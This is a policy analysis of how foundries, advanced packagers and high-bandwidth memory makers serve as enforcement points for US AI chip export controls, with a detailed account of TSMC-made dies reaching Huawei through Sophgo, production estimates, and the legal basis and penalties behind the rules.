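# Foundries, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory suppliers as enforcement points for AI chip rules

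## How an AI chip is made and which steps designers share

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Most companies that design accelerators own no chip factory, so they pay a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Designers buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from one of three firms. TSMC usually then joins the processor and memory into one working part.

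Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, placed a heavier duty on chip factories, known as foundries. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due-diligence rule, requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless a source that BIS trusts shows otherwise. Researchers who want international limits on AI development have proposed checking for cheating at the same few factories. Both groups hope to bind every chip designer, including those unknown to officials, through a handful of suppliers. Whether this can work depends on who handles a chip at each step of production and what they can find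 out about it.

### From layout to server

An accelerator similar to a recent Nvidia GPU has two compute dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and eight stacks of memory. The designer's engineers decide what the dies will compute and how fast, describe them in code, and use design software to turn the code into a layout, a map of every layer of transistors and wiring. At this stage the designer knows everything about the chip and doesn't need to share any of it.

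Some companies get outside help designing their chips. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develops the Trainium accelerator with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to the *Methodology* for a dataset on chip components from the research institute Epoch AI. The company that deals with the factory may therefore not be the one that will use the chip.

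At tape-out, the designer or its partner hands the finished layout to the foundry. The foundry uses it to make masks (patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the chip) and builds up the layers on silicon wafers. Each layout is made for one foundry's process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (nm), so a designer that one foundry turns away must redo much of the design work to use another. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, Amazon's Trainium2 uses a 5 nm process, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3 nm processes.

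A foundry holds the complete geometry of the chip it makes, but it may not know how well the chip will perform. BIS explains in the 2025 rule that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and that working out a chip's performance from the file is hard even with permission. The foundry can directly verify the node, because it runs the process itself, and it knows the size of the die. However, it may not know how many of those dies will be packaged together in the finished product. BIS describes how a customer could exploit this by ordering a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hiring another company to build it into a package that exceeds the legal performance limit.

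After fabrication, a machine touches fine probes to each die on the wafer and records which ones work, a step called wafer test. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies, which is called dicing. The foundry may do this work itself or send the wafers to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, which packages and tests chips for others. The designer normally supplies the test program. Whoever runs it learns how many dies work, which is useful for counting chips, but learns little about what the finished accelerator will be able to do.

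High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a different factory than the compute die. It consists of stacked memory dies and sits right beside the compute die so that data can move quickly between the two. An HBM maker knows how many stacks it has sold and to whom, but it needs to know little about the processor they will be used with.

Packaging joins the parts, and the main method for accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how CoWoS places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring that allows far more connections than conventional packaging. The packager is the first company after the designer to see all the parts together. It can count the compute dies and check for HBM, which the foundry often cannot do.

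A designer that BIS has not vetted can still overcome the presumption that its chip is subject to AI export controls if an approved packager attests that the final package holds few enough transistors. BIS approved 24 packaging companies in January 2025, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries. A foundry that packages the chip itself does not have to rely on the customer's word for what the final product contains.

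In the final test, the packaged chip is powered up and run, and its performance can be measured directly for the first time. The chip then goes to the designer or to the partner that handles production. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the same dataset notes that Google and Amazon hold no stock of finished chips because their partners hold it. Other firms mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting of AI investment, describes this segment as much harder to trace because of the number of components involved, with work spread across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

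The order of the steps matters for enforcement because they are weeks apart. Epoch estimates that the foundry makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A foundry that refuses an order therefore stops a chip about four months before it could reach a customer. If the foundry becomes suspicious later, it can still act, but only while it or a packager it trusts has the dies.

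### Many designers, few suppliers

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the largest American designers of accelerators. Meta, Microsoft and Tesla also design their own, start-ups such as Cerebras sell unusual ones, and in China Huawei designs the Ascend series. BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. A foundry may rely on an approved designer's own statement of a chip's performance. Many of the listed firms have no accelerator of their own, but all of them can order advanced chips. The list contains only companies that BIS had already reviewed.

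There are far fewer suppliers than chip designers. Epoch estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic capacity, and Samsung and Intel are the other firms outside China that can compete for this work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC also does most of the packaging.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain, puts several of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. To compute it, one squares each firm's market share, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

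HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal-sized firms score 2,500. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's figure is 4,174 for HBM and 8,100 for advanced packaging. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, about 2.4 for memory and 1.2 for packaging.

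These numbers don't justify regulating suppliers by themselves, because chip design is concentrated too. Akimitsu also reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. That firm is Nvidia, and squaring its share alone gives nearly 7,400, well above the score for memory. A regulator who only wanted to cover most of the world's accelerators could write rules just for Nvidia.

The case for enforcing the rules through suppliers has to rest on the remaining 14% and on whoever joins it next. Designers can appear, change names or set up a subsidiary abroad within months, since a new one needs good engineers, software licences and money. Foundries can't do the same, because a new leading-edge foundry needs plants that cost tens of billions of dollars and know-how that rivals have found very hard to copy.

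Governments could also apply controls further upstream, at ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Its market scores 10,000, the maximum, on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. But each machine prints many different designs, and ASML has no part in choosing them. Controls on ASML therefore determine who can build an advanced factory, but to control which chips an existing factory makes, a government has to apply its rules to the factory itself.

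The suppliers also differ in how much of their business is AI. Epoch finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 (its *Explorer* analysis shows the packaging share falling to 80–85% as TSMC expanded), but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most leading-edge wafers become phone, PC and networking chips. Accelerators are hardest to recognise at the foundry because every advanced design must pass through it, whatever its purpose. The foundry has to pick them out from a much larger number of other orders, using information that customers may have reason to falsify. In a packaging line or an HBM order book, nearly everything is an accelerator or part of one.

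### The argument for regulating the suppliers

The argument for regulating suppliers is that every accelerator needs an input only a few firms can provide. A duty on those firms therefore applies to every accelerator, whoever designed it, and the regulator does not have to find the designer first.

This would close some gaps that rules addressed to designers or sellers leave open. Front companies and start-ups that nobody has listed still have to order wafers. A firm that builds accelerators for its own data centres, as Google and Amazon mostly do, may never sell a chip, so a rule triggered by sales could miss it, but it still has to buy memory and packaging. BIS gives a version of this reasoning in the 2025 rule. It says reports should come from foundries because only a few can make such chips, and because they can help verify the much wider set of designers and packagers they work with.

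The general idea predates AI policy. Akimitsu traces it to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with authority over the central nodes of an economic network can use them to deny access to adversaries and to gather information from what passes through. The proposals for chips include both uses.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large clusters of chips are detectable, their owners can exclude others from using them, the chips can be counted, and their supply chain is concentrated. They argue that this concentration strengthens the other three properties, because a good that comes from a few factories is much easier to count and withhold. Governments could use these properties,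 they say, to see who is building what, steer computing power towards some actors or uses, and respond when someone breaks a rule. They also say that the supply chain could change.

By 2026 the argument has become more specific and ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes to begin by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that six of the eight proposals they compare for international AI agreements include some form of chip production tracking. In the regime they consider sufficient, inspectors would follow every new accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could feasibly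 halt production if tracking failed, because so few plants exist. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that following new chips out of the factory is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and that governments should try to keep the industry concentrated.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. This is a major limitation because one company in Taiwan owns most of the relevant logic and packaging capacity. Their fallback of halting production also looks more disruptive than they suggest. Monitoring AI chip production would have only small effects on other industries, according to the draft treaty's commentary, and this is plausible. But by Epoch's figures, halting all advanced logic production would stop about seven wafers of other products for every wafer of accelerators. Halting CoWoS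 packaging or HBM production would do far less damage to other industries.

A duty on these suppliers covers every competitive accelerator only if no one can make one without them, and China already has a domestic supply chain that produces notable AI chips. Some government must also have authority over the suppliers, which for the United States means applying its rules to factories abroad.

It is less clear how long this concentration will last. Barnett thinks a new way of making chips without giant factories is unlikely to appear soon, since manufacturing methods in this industry have taken decades to mature. That seems right, but more suppliers can enter the market using existing methods. I-Connect007's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* reports that Google plans to use Intel's packaging technology for its 2027 TPU and that Meta is considering it too. For a regulator, an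 extra supplier is a small complication if it falls under the same government's authority and a serious problem if it doesn't.

### Refusing, reporting and requiring features

People who call for enforcement at the foundry may have quite different duties in mind, and each needs different information.

Rules could require a supplier to refuse certain customers or orders, and US law already does this through a licence requirement. When a chip falls under the presumption and nobody overcomes it, the foundry or packager must not ship it without a licence wherever a confirmed high-end accelerator would need one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS tightened the rule in November 2026 by narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. (An authorized designer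 is one that BIS has not yet fully vetted but that meets conditions on its location and ownership and agrees to supply information.) To carry out this duty well, a foundry has to know who the customer really is and what the finished chip can do, both of which a dishonest customer will try to hide.

A duty to report production is less demanding, because the supplier hands over its own records and officials look for patterns in them. Under the 2025 rule, foundries must send BIS quarterly reports on the relevant chips they make for authorized designers. Each report includes the designer's name and address, the product names, the quantity sold and a completed customer-vetting form. The reports do not cover approved designers, which include Nvidia and the other large firms. BIS therefore learns about less familiar customers but gets far less than the full count of new accelerators that the treaty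 proposals would need. A fuller count would take little extra technical work, since foundries and packagers already have the numbers.

The remaining duty, which is still only a proposal, would require foundries to refuse to make, and packagers to refuse to finish, any accelerator that lacks a required governance feature. This is a function built into the chip to support rules on its use, such as a location check or a record of how much computing it has done. A few factories could then set a minimum standard for everyone's hardware, but many of the features are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and lists tamper-resistant on-chip metering among those that still need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely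 enough, and warns that the industry may not stay this concentrated for much longer than that.

Even if a feature were finished, someone would have to confirm that a given design includes it and that it works. A foundry would have to check this from the design file, which its contract may forbid it to analyse. Final test looks like a better place for the check because the chip is running by then, although it has already been made.

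## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

The foundry due-diligence rule came after TSMC made AI dies that ended up with Huawei, which it had stopped supplying four years earlier. TSMC appears not to have known that Huawei was getting them. According to press reports, another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, ordered the dies. An outside laboratory found them only after Huawei had built them into finished accelerators.

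### From the 2020 cut-off to Sophgo's orders

TSMC openly made Huawei's first large accelerator, the Ascend 910 of 2019. *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, from TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, identifies the process as N7+, one of TSMC's 7 nm nodes. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that China's leadership had told government agencies and many state-owned firms to drop foreign technology within three years. Huawei hoped to sell many more such chips and was preparing to meet the resulting demand with a 7 nm accelerator from TSMC.

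The United States tightened its export rules on Huawei in May 2020 and again in August. TSMC states in its annual report for 2022 that it stopped shipping products to Huawei on 15 September 2020. As CSIS notes, further controls in October 2022 should have cut off every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips from TSMC, whether or not it was connected to Huawei.

Sophgo was not on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. It designs general processors and AI chips for specific jobs such as video analysis. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, Sophgo's reported co-founder is Micree Zhan, who heads Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. heise online found the alleged link to Huawei surprising because Zhan had a lot to lose, as Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes.

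According to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), a third party places such orders in its own name, and the chips then go to the company that wanted them. TSMC and Sophgo have not published the dates of Sophgo's orders, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that Huawei obtained the dies in 2024.

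### The teardown and what followed

The arrangement came to light through the Ascend 910B, the accelerator that succeeded the 910. Huawei maintained it had never launched a 910B, but heise online cites unofficial reports that Baidu and other large Chinese internet companies had been receiving it since 2022. Press reports generally named SMIC, China's largest foundry, as the chip's manufacturer.

On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. Accounts differ on when TechInsights released its findings. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* dates the release to 9 October, but Bicheno (2024), in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, wrote on 23 October that the findings were still unpublished. BIS and TSMC representatives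 had reportedly met in mid-October to discuss whether Chinese companies could be siphoning off TSMC's technology.

TSMC learned of the problem from TechInsights, not from its own checks. It told the US and Taiwanese authorities that month. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says it notified them that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or built into such an entity's product. Within days it stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sources told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered a chip matching the one in the 910B.

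Sophgo denied any connection. It said in a statement that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this.

Once sources reported the match with Sophgo's order, it became hard to believe the innocent explanation that the 910B die came from chips Huawei had stockpiled before the cut-off. That had been possible in principle. heise online's *Surprise* points out that Huawei had reportedly stockpiled billions of euros' worth of chips in 2020, and in late 2023 was still launching a laptop with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

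The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore, effective 16 January 2025. Most are Sophgo companies, and one of the Singapore entries is a firm called PowerAir. All 16 now need a licence for anything subject to US export rules, including many goods made abroad with US technology, and officials refuse these licences by default.

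BIS wrote that it listed the companies because they contribute to advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, because they supply Chinese public security agencies, and because they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that Sophgo had already passed dies to Huawei. The public case against Sophgo is therefore strong but circumstantial. It is based mainly on the reported match and on anonymous officials, and BIS published no order documents or shipping records with the listing.

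The Bureau of Industry and Security released the foundry due-diligence rule alongside the listing. In its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), Under Secretary Alan Estevez described the new duties as a way to hold foundries accountable for checking where their chips go.

The Entity List notice also shows how awkward it is to control companies by name. BIS lists four aliases for Sophgo's main company and others for several of its units, with a street address for each entry, often a single room in an office building. The notice gives two names for the Chengdu unit, Suanfeng in the explanation and Suanze in the legal entry.

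### How analysts identify the factory

A designer decides which circuits go on a die, but the foundry determines much of how they are built. Each process has its own transistor spacing, metal wiring layers and memory bit cells, the repeated circuits that each store one bit. Chips from different customers share these structures if they are made on the same process, but the structures differ between foundries even when both call their process "7 nm".

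To find them, a laboratory removes the package, photographs the die and cuts through it to see the layers from the side. Analysts measure the structures under an electron microscope and compare them with chips whose origin they know. TechInsights' study of the original Ascend 910 covers the process node, wiring stack, bit cells and estimated manufacturing cost.

For the 910B, TechInsights matched the main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7 nm process meant for high clock speeds. This is much better evidence than the general look of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* had earlier compared photographs of the 910 and 910B dies and attributed the 910B to SMIC. The photographs showed how Huawei had arranged the cores, which can look the same whichever foundry makes the chip. (SMIC made 910B dies too, so the attribution may have been right for that particular sample.)

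TechInsights also examined the package and found the compute die and several HBM stacks on a silicon interposer, an arrangement very close to TSMC's CoWoS. Details such as the epoxy casting ruled out Samsung's and Intel's methods, and the analysts suspected that a Chinese company had copied TSMC's. If they were right, TSMC made the compute die and a company in China assembled the accelerator. The evidence for the packaging is weaker than for the die, because the analysts inferred who did it from a resemblance to TSMC's method.

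The dies seem to have left TSMC before anyone added memory. If TSMC had packaged the accelerator, as it usually does, it would have seen the memory too.

A teardown of a single sample is enough to prove that a leak happened, but investigators need other evidence to determine who ordered the die and how many others exist.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

The first estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, which wrote in 2024 that Huawei had secured thousands of advanced wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. It considered this a low volume compared with SMIC's output. CSIS calculates that a wafer can hold about 80 dies the size of the 910B's (665.61 mm²), so 5,000 wafers, for example, would hold about 400,000.

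Estimates in 2025 were several times higher. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS adds "if true" and does not explain how the officials got the number. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) gave a figure of 2.9 million dies and wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. They believed that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in both the 910B and the newer 910C, the reverse of their firm's view the previous autumn.

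The figures of 2.9 million dies and $500 million are at least consistent with each other, although they come from the same firm and could both be wrong. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers if every die worked, or almost $14,000 per wafer. Some dies always fail, so the true number of wafers would be higher and the price per wafer lower. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies, and 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of about 73%. Both results are plausible for a mature process.

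An Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Two million dies are therefore enough for a million 910Cs if every die works and every chip survives packaging. However, industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and each failure can waste two good dies as well as the memory.

The total shrinks much further if the officials were counting every die on the wafers, including defective ones. CSIS reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. The middle row of the table applies that rate as a pessimistic case.

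| Estimate | Working dies | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs if 75% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, all dies work | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| CSIS, 41.5% of dies work | 830,000 | 415,000 | about 311,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, all dies work | 2,900,000 | 1,450,000 | about 1,090,000 |

Huawei used the dies in both 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues convert their 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That split uses every die, so it leaves no allowance for packaging losses. If a quarter of each model failed in packaging, the total would fall from 1.85 million accelerators to about 1.39 million.

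Tom's Hardware disputed the CSIS account, arguing that a 910C contains a single compute die and that SMIC makes it. However, CSIS and SemiAnalysis both describe a two-die chip. If the 910C had only one, the same stock of dies would make twice as many chips.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 2025 figure was partly a forecast, because they published it in September. Together these shipments would contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Huawei would have needed roughly 2.4 to 2.8 million to produce them, allowing for the 25% packaging loss on the 910Cs.

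By this calculation, 2.9 million TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years, with a few left over. The 2 million that CSIS estimated could have supplied most of them. The shipment figures and the larger die estimate aren't independent, because both come from SemiAnalysis. But even if the true number was closer to 1 million, TSMC's dies would have been a large part of Huawei's accelerator business when SMIC was struggling to make enough working ones.

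For scale, CSIS cites reports that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, to China in 2024. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C has about 60% of an Nvidia H100's performance when running a trained model, and that the Ascend chips were unattractive for training. On that basis, a million 910Cs would match about 600,000 H100s for running models, and fewer once Huawei's weaker software is taken into account.

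### The 910C teardowns and the age of the dies

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found dies made by TSMC in multiple samples, and that the package also contained older HBM from foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware had been wrong to credit SMIC, at least for those samples.

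The finding raised the possibility that TSMC had made the dies after October 2024, which would mean Huawei had found a second way to obtain TSMC dies after TSMC knew about the first. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and was neither more recently made nor more advanced.

This is the more likely explanation, because a 910C uses two of the dies that go into a 910B, so Huawei could launch the newer accelerator from existing stock. The teardown doesn't prove it, though, because two dies from the same design and process look alike whether TSMC made them a month or two years apart. TSMC's production records could establish when the dies were made, but TSMC has an obvious interest in the answer.

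SemiAnalysis has made wider allegations. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues reported a rumour, which they couldn't verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company. By September they were more confident about other kinds of chip, writing that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's networking switches through shell companies, and its data-centre processor on a 5 nm process. TSMC's statement about the 910C die doesn't address this. Such chips may fall below the performance limits for AI accelerators, but the restrictions on Huawei would still apply to them. The allegation deserves less confidence than the Ascend finding because so far it rests on SemiAnalysis's own reporting, whereas TechInsights had physical evidence.

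### What TSMC could have noticed

No public evidence shows that anyone at TSMC recognised the chip as Huawei's, but some writers doubt that anyone could have deceived the company. According to heise online, no company could order chips from TSMC without TSMC realising what it was making. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* calls it impossible to pass off such a complex Huawei design as an intermediary's own work. Their argument rests on the chip's complexity, but a foundry's engineers can make sure that they can manufacture a layout without asking who designed it.

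TSMC had reasons to look harder at Sophgo, although a real company with its own products and a connection to Bitmain would have attracted less suspicion than a shell company. Half a billion dollars of wafers is a large order for a firm known for video-analysis chips, and a die of 665 mm² is more than three-quarters of the largest area that standard lithography machines can print in one exposure. Sophgo could have answered that it was moving into data-centre chips, as other Chinese designers were, but TSMC could then have asked who was going to buy them. The profit on the order gave TSMC little reason to press the point. SemiAnalysis accused TSMC in 2024 of weak checks on end customers, and the size of this order makes the charge hard to dismiss.

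Checking the design would have meant asking whether the chip was powerful enough to need a licence for any Chinese customer, and whether it was Huawei's. TSMC knew the process and the die size, and a 7 nm die that large might have been subject to the controls. It could therefore have asked for proof of the chip's performance even without suspecting that Huawei was involved.

Recognising Huawei's work would have been harder, but TSMC had an unusual advantage because it had made the original Ascend 910 and had worked from its layout. The published photographs show many similarities between the 910 and the 910B, along with clear differences such as fewer cores. Huawei had also moved from N7+ to N7HPC, which would have required its engineers to redraw much of the layout, so software looking for identical shapes might have found few. An engineer comparing the overall arrangement of the two dies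 would have been more likely to notice the resemblance. But foundries promise customers confidentiality, which makes it delicate to search one customer's files for signs of another's design without a legal duty to do so.

Tom's Hardware also reports that TSMC had earlier discovered an attempt to have the 910B made there and refused the work. If this is accurate, it badly weakens TSMC's excuse, because the company would have known that Huawei was trying to get this chip made and would have had some idea of what to look for in later orders.

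TSMC's public defence, set out in its annual report for 2024, is that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. The Taipei Times (2025) covered this as TSMC's account of why compliance is difficult. The following year's report adds that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which foundries may be unable to verify for themselves. It also names TSMC's own customers among those who might divert chips, where the earlier report had referred to business partners and third parties.

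TSMC is right that it can't follow every die around the world. It makes chips for many products, and a dishonest customer can redirect a shipment after delivery. But that defence doesn't cover the size of the order, the size of the die or its resemblance to the Ascend 910, all of which TSMC could see before anything left the factory. The claim about performance is more relevant, and US officials have since shifted that burden onto the foundries. The November 2026 rule stops them from relying on a customer's stated specifications (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

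TSMC could also have seen more of where the dies went by insisting on packaging them itself or sending them to a packager it trusted. Even without that, someone could have checked whether Sophgo was selling products that contained the dies. A legitimate order for 2 million large AI dies should put many accelerators on the market under the customer's own name. Nobody seems to have looked for them, and the discovery came only after TechInsights obtained a Huawei accelerator.

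By then TSMC could stop future shipments but could not recover the dies. In September 2025, eleven months after the halt, Patel and colleagues still expected Huawei's stock to last up to nine more months.

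## Legal power over foreign factories and the penalties behind it

TSMC made dies in Taiwan for Sophgo, a Chinese customer, but the rules that mattered most were American. The United States claims authority over such orders because chipmakers use American machines and software to fill them. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could in theory reject that claim, but they comply, mainly because the United States could penalize them if they didn't.

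### From American tools to a licence

US export rules cover goods that leave the United States, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods that never enter the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it asserts jurisdiction over certain items that foreign companies make with US technology, software or tools. It does so only for specific combinations of item, destination, end user and end use. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines can therefore make most ordinary chips for most customers without falling under US export rules.

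The version for AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, which dates from October 2022. It covers a die only if the die is a direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant meets this test if even one major component, meaning a piece of equipment essential to production, is such a product. Leading-edge foundries all use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so in practice every advanced die meets this condition, whoever ordered it.

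For the rule to apply, the chip must also belong to a listed category, such as 3A090, which covers the most powerful AI chips. A phone processor made on the same machines normally isn't in one.

The last condition is the destination, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened in stages. At first the rule covered AI chips bound for China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added many other countries. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. After that, a Chinese designer could not lawfully avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

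In January 2025 the Biden administration made the rule's scope worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes this as a global licensing system meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted safeguards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS repealed most of it in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h).

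Worldwide scope matters most when the buyer is a front company. Under the narrower versions, US authority over a die in Taiwan depended on where the die was going or who owned the buyer, which are the facts a front company is set up to hide. With worldwide scope, US rules cover a powerful AI chip from the moment the foundry makes it, and they still cover it if someone resells it.

A sale can fall under the rules without needing a licence. A Taiwanese foundry can normally sell an accelerator to a genuine Taiwanese or American designer without one, but it needs a licence to sell the same chip to a Chinese designer or its European subsidiary. In November 2026 BIS also began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It cited the risk of diversion.

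Exports that require a licence can sometimes still be approved. Under a policy that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, officials consider some chips for China case by case. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The applicant must also show that the order won't take foundry capacity away from American customers, so the policy affects how a factory in Taiwan divides its production.

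These rules would be unworkable if every manufacturing step needed its own licence, because a die may travel from a foundry in Taiwan to a packager in Malaysia and on to a warehouse elsewhere before anyone can use it. License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing), which BIS created in January 2025 and kept in November 2026, addresses this problem. Under its original terms, private companies may send one another controlled chips for development, production or storage without a licence. The recipient can't be in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent in one. The exception doesn't cover using the finished chips in a data centre.

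The exception has become more important now that Malaysia and Singapore, which both have large packaging industries, are on the licence list. A dishonest customer might also try to use it to avoid detection, since a shipment to a packager looks like ordinary production. The protection therefore depends on how well the foundry knows the packager and its owners.

### The largest possible fine

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation. It is either a fixed sum F ($300,000 in the original text, which officials raise with inflation) or twice the value V of the transaction, whichever is greater:

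maximum penalty = max(F, 2V)

For expensive goods, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials settled a case over 56 shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and Applied Materials paid about $252 million, the statutory maximum according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

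If Huawei obtained $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, as Patel and colleagues reported, TSMC's maximum penalty under the same formula would be $1 billion. Reuters' sources mentioned "$1 billion or more" in April 2025, and TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* traces that figure to the same doubling rule. The match is only weak confirmation, because the two numbers appeared within the same month and one could have been derived from the other. With 5,000 wafers at $10,000 each, which is closer to the first public estimates, the maximum would be $100 million.

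Actual penalties are often far below the maximum. The German company Bosch paid half the value of what it had sold to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, in a case based on the foreign direct product rule.

| Case | Value of goods | Maximum (2V) | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
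|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $144 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
| Seagate, 2023 | about $1.1 billion | about $2.2 billion | $300 million | about 0.27 |
| TSMC and Sophgo | $500 million (reported) | $1 billion | none announced | – |

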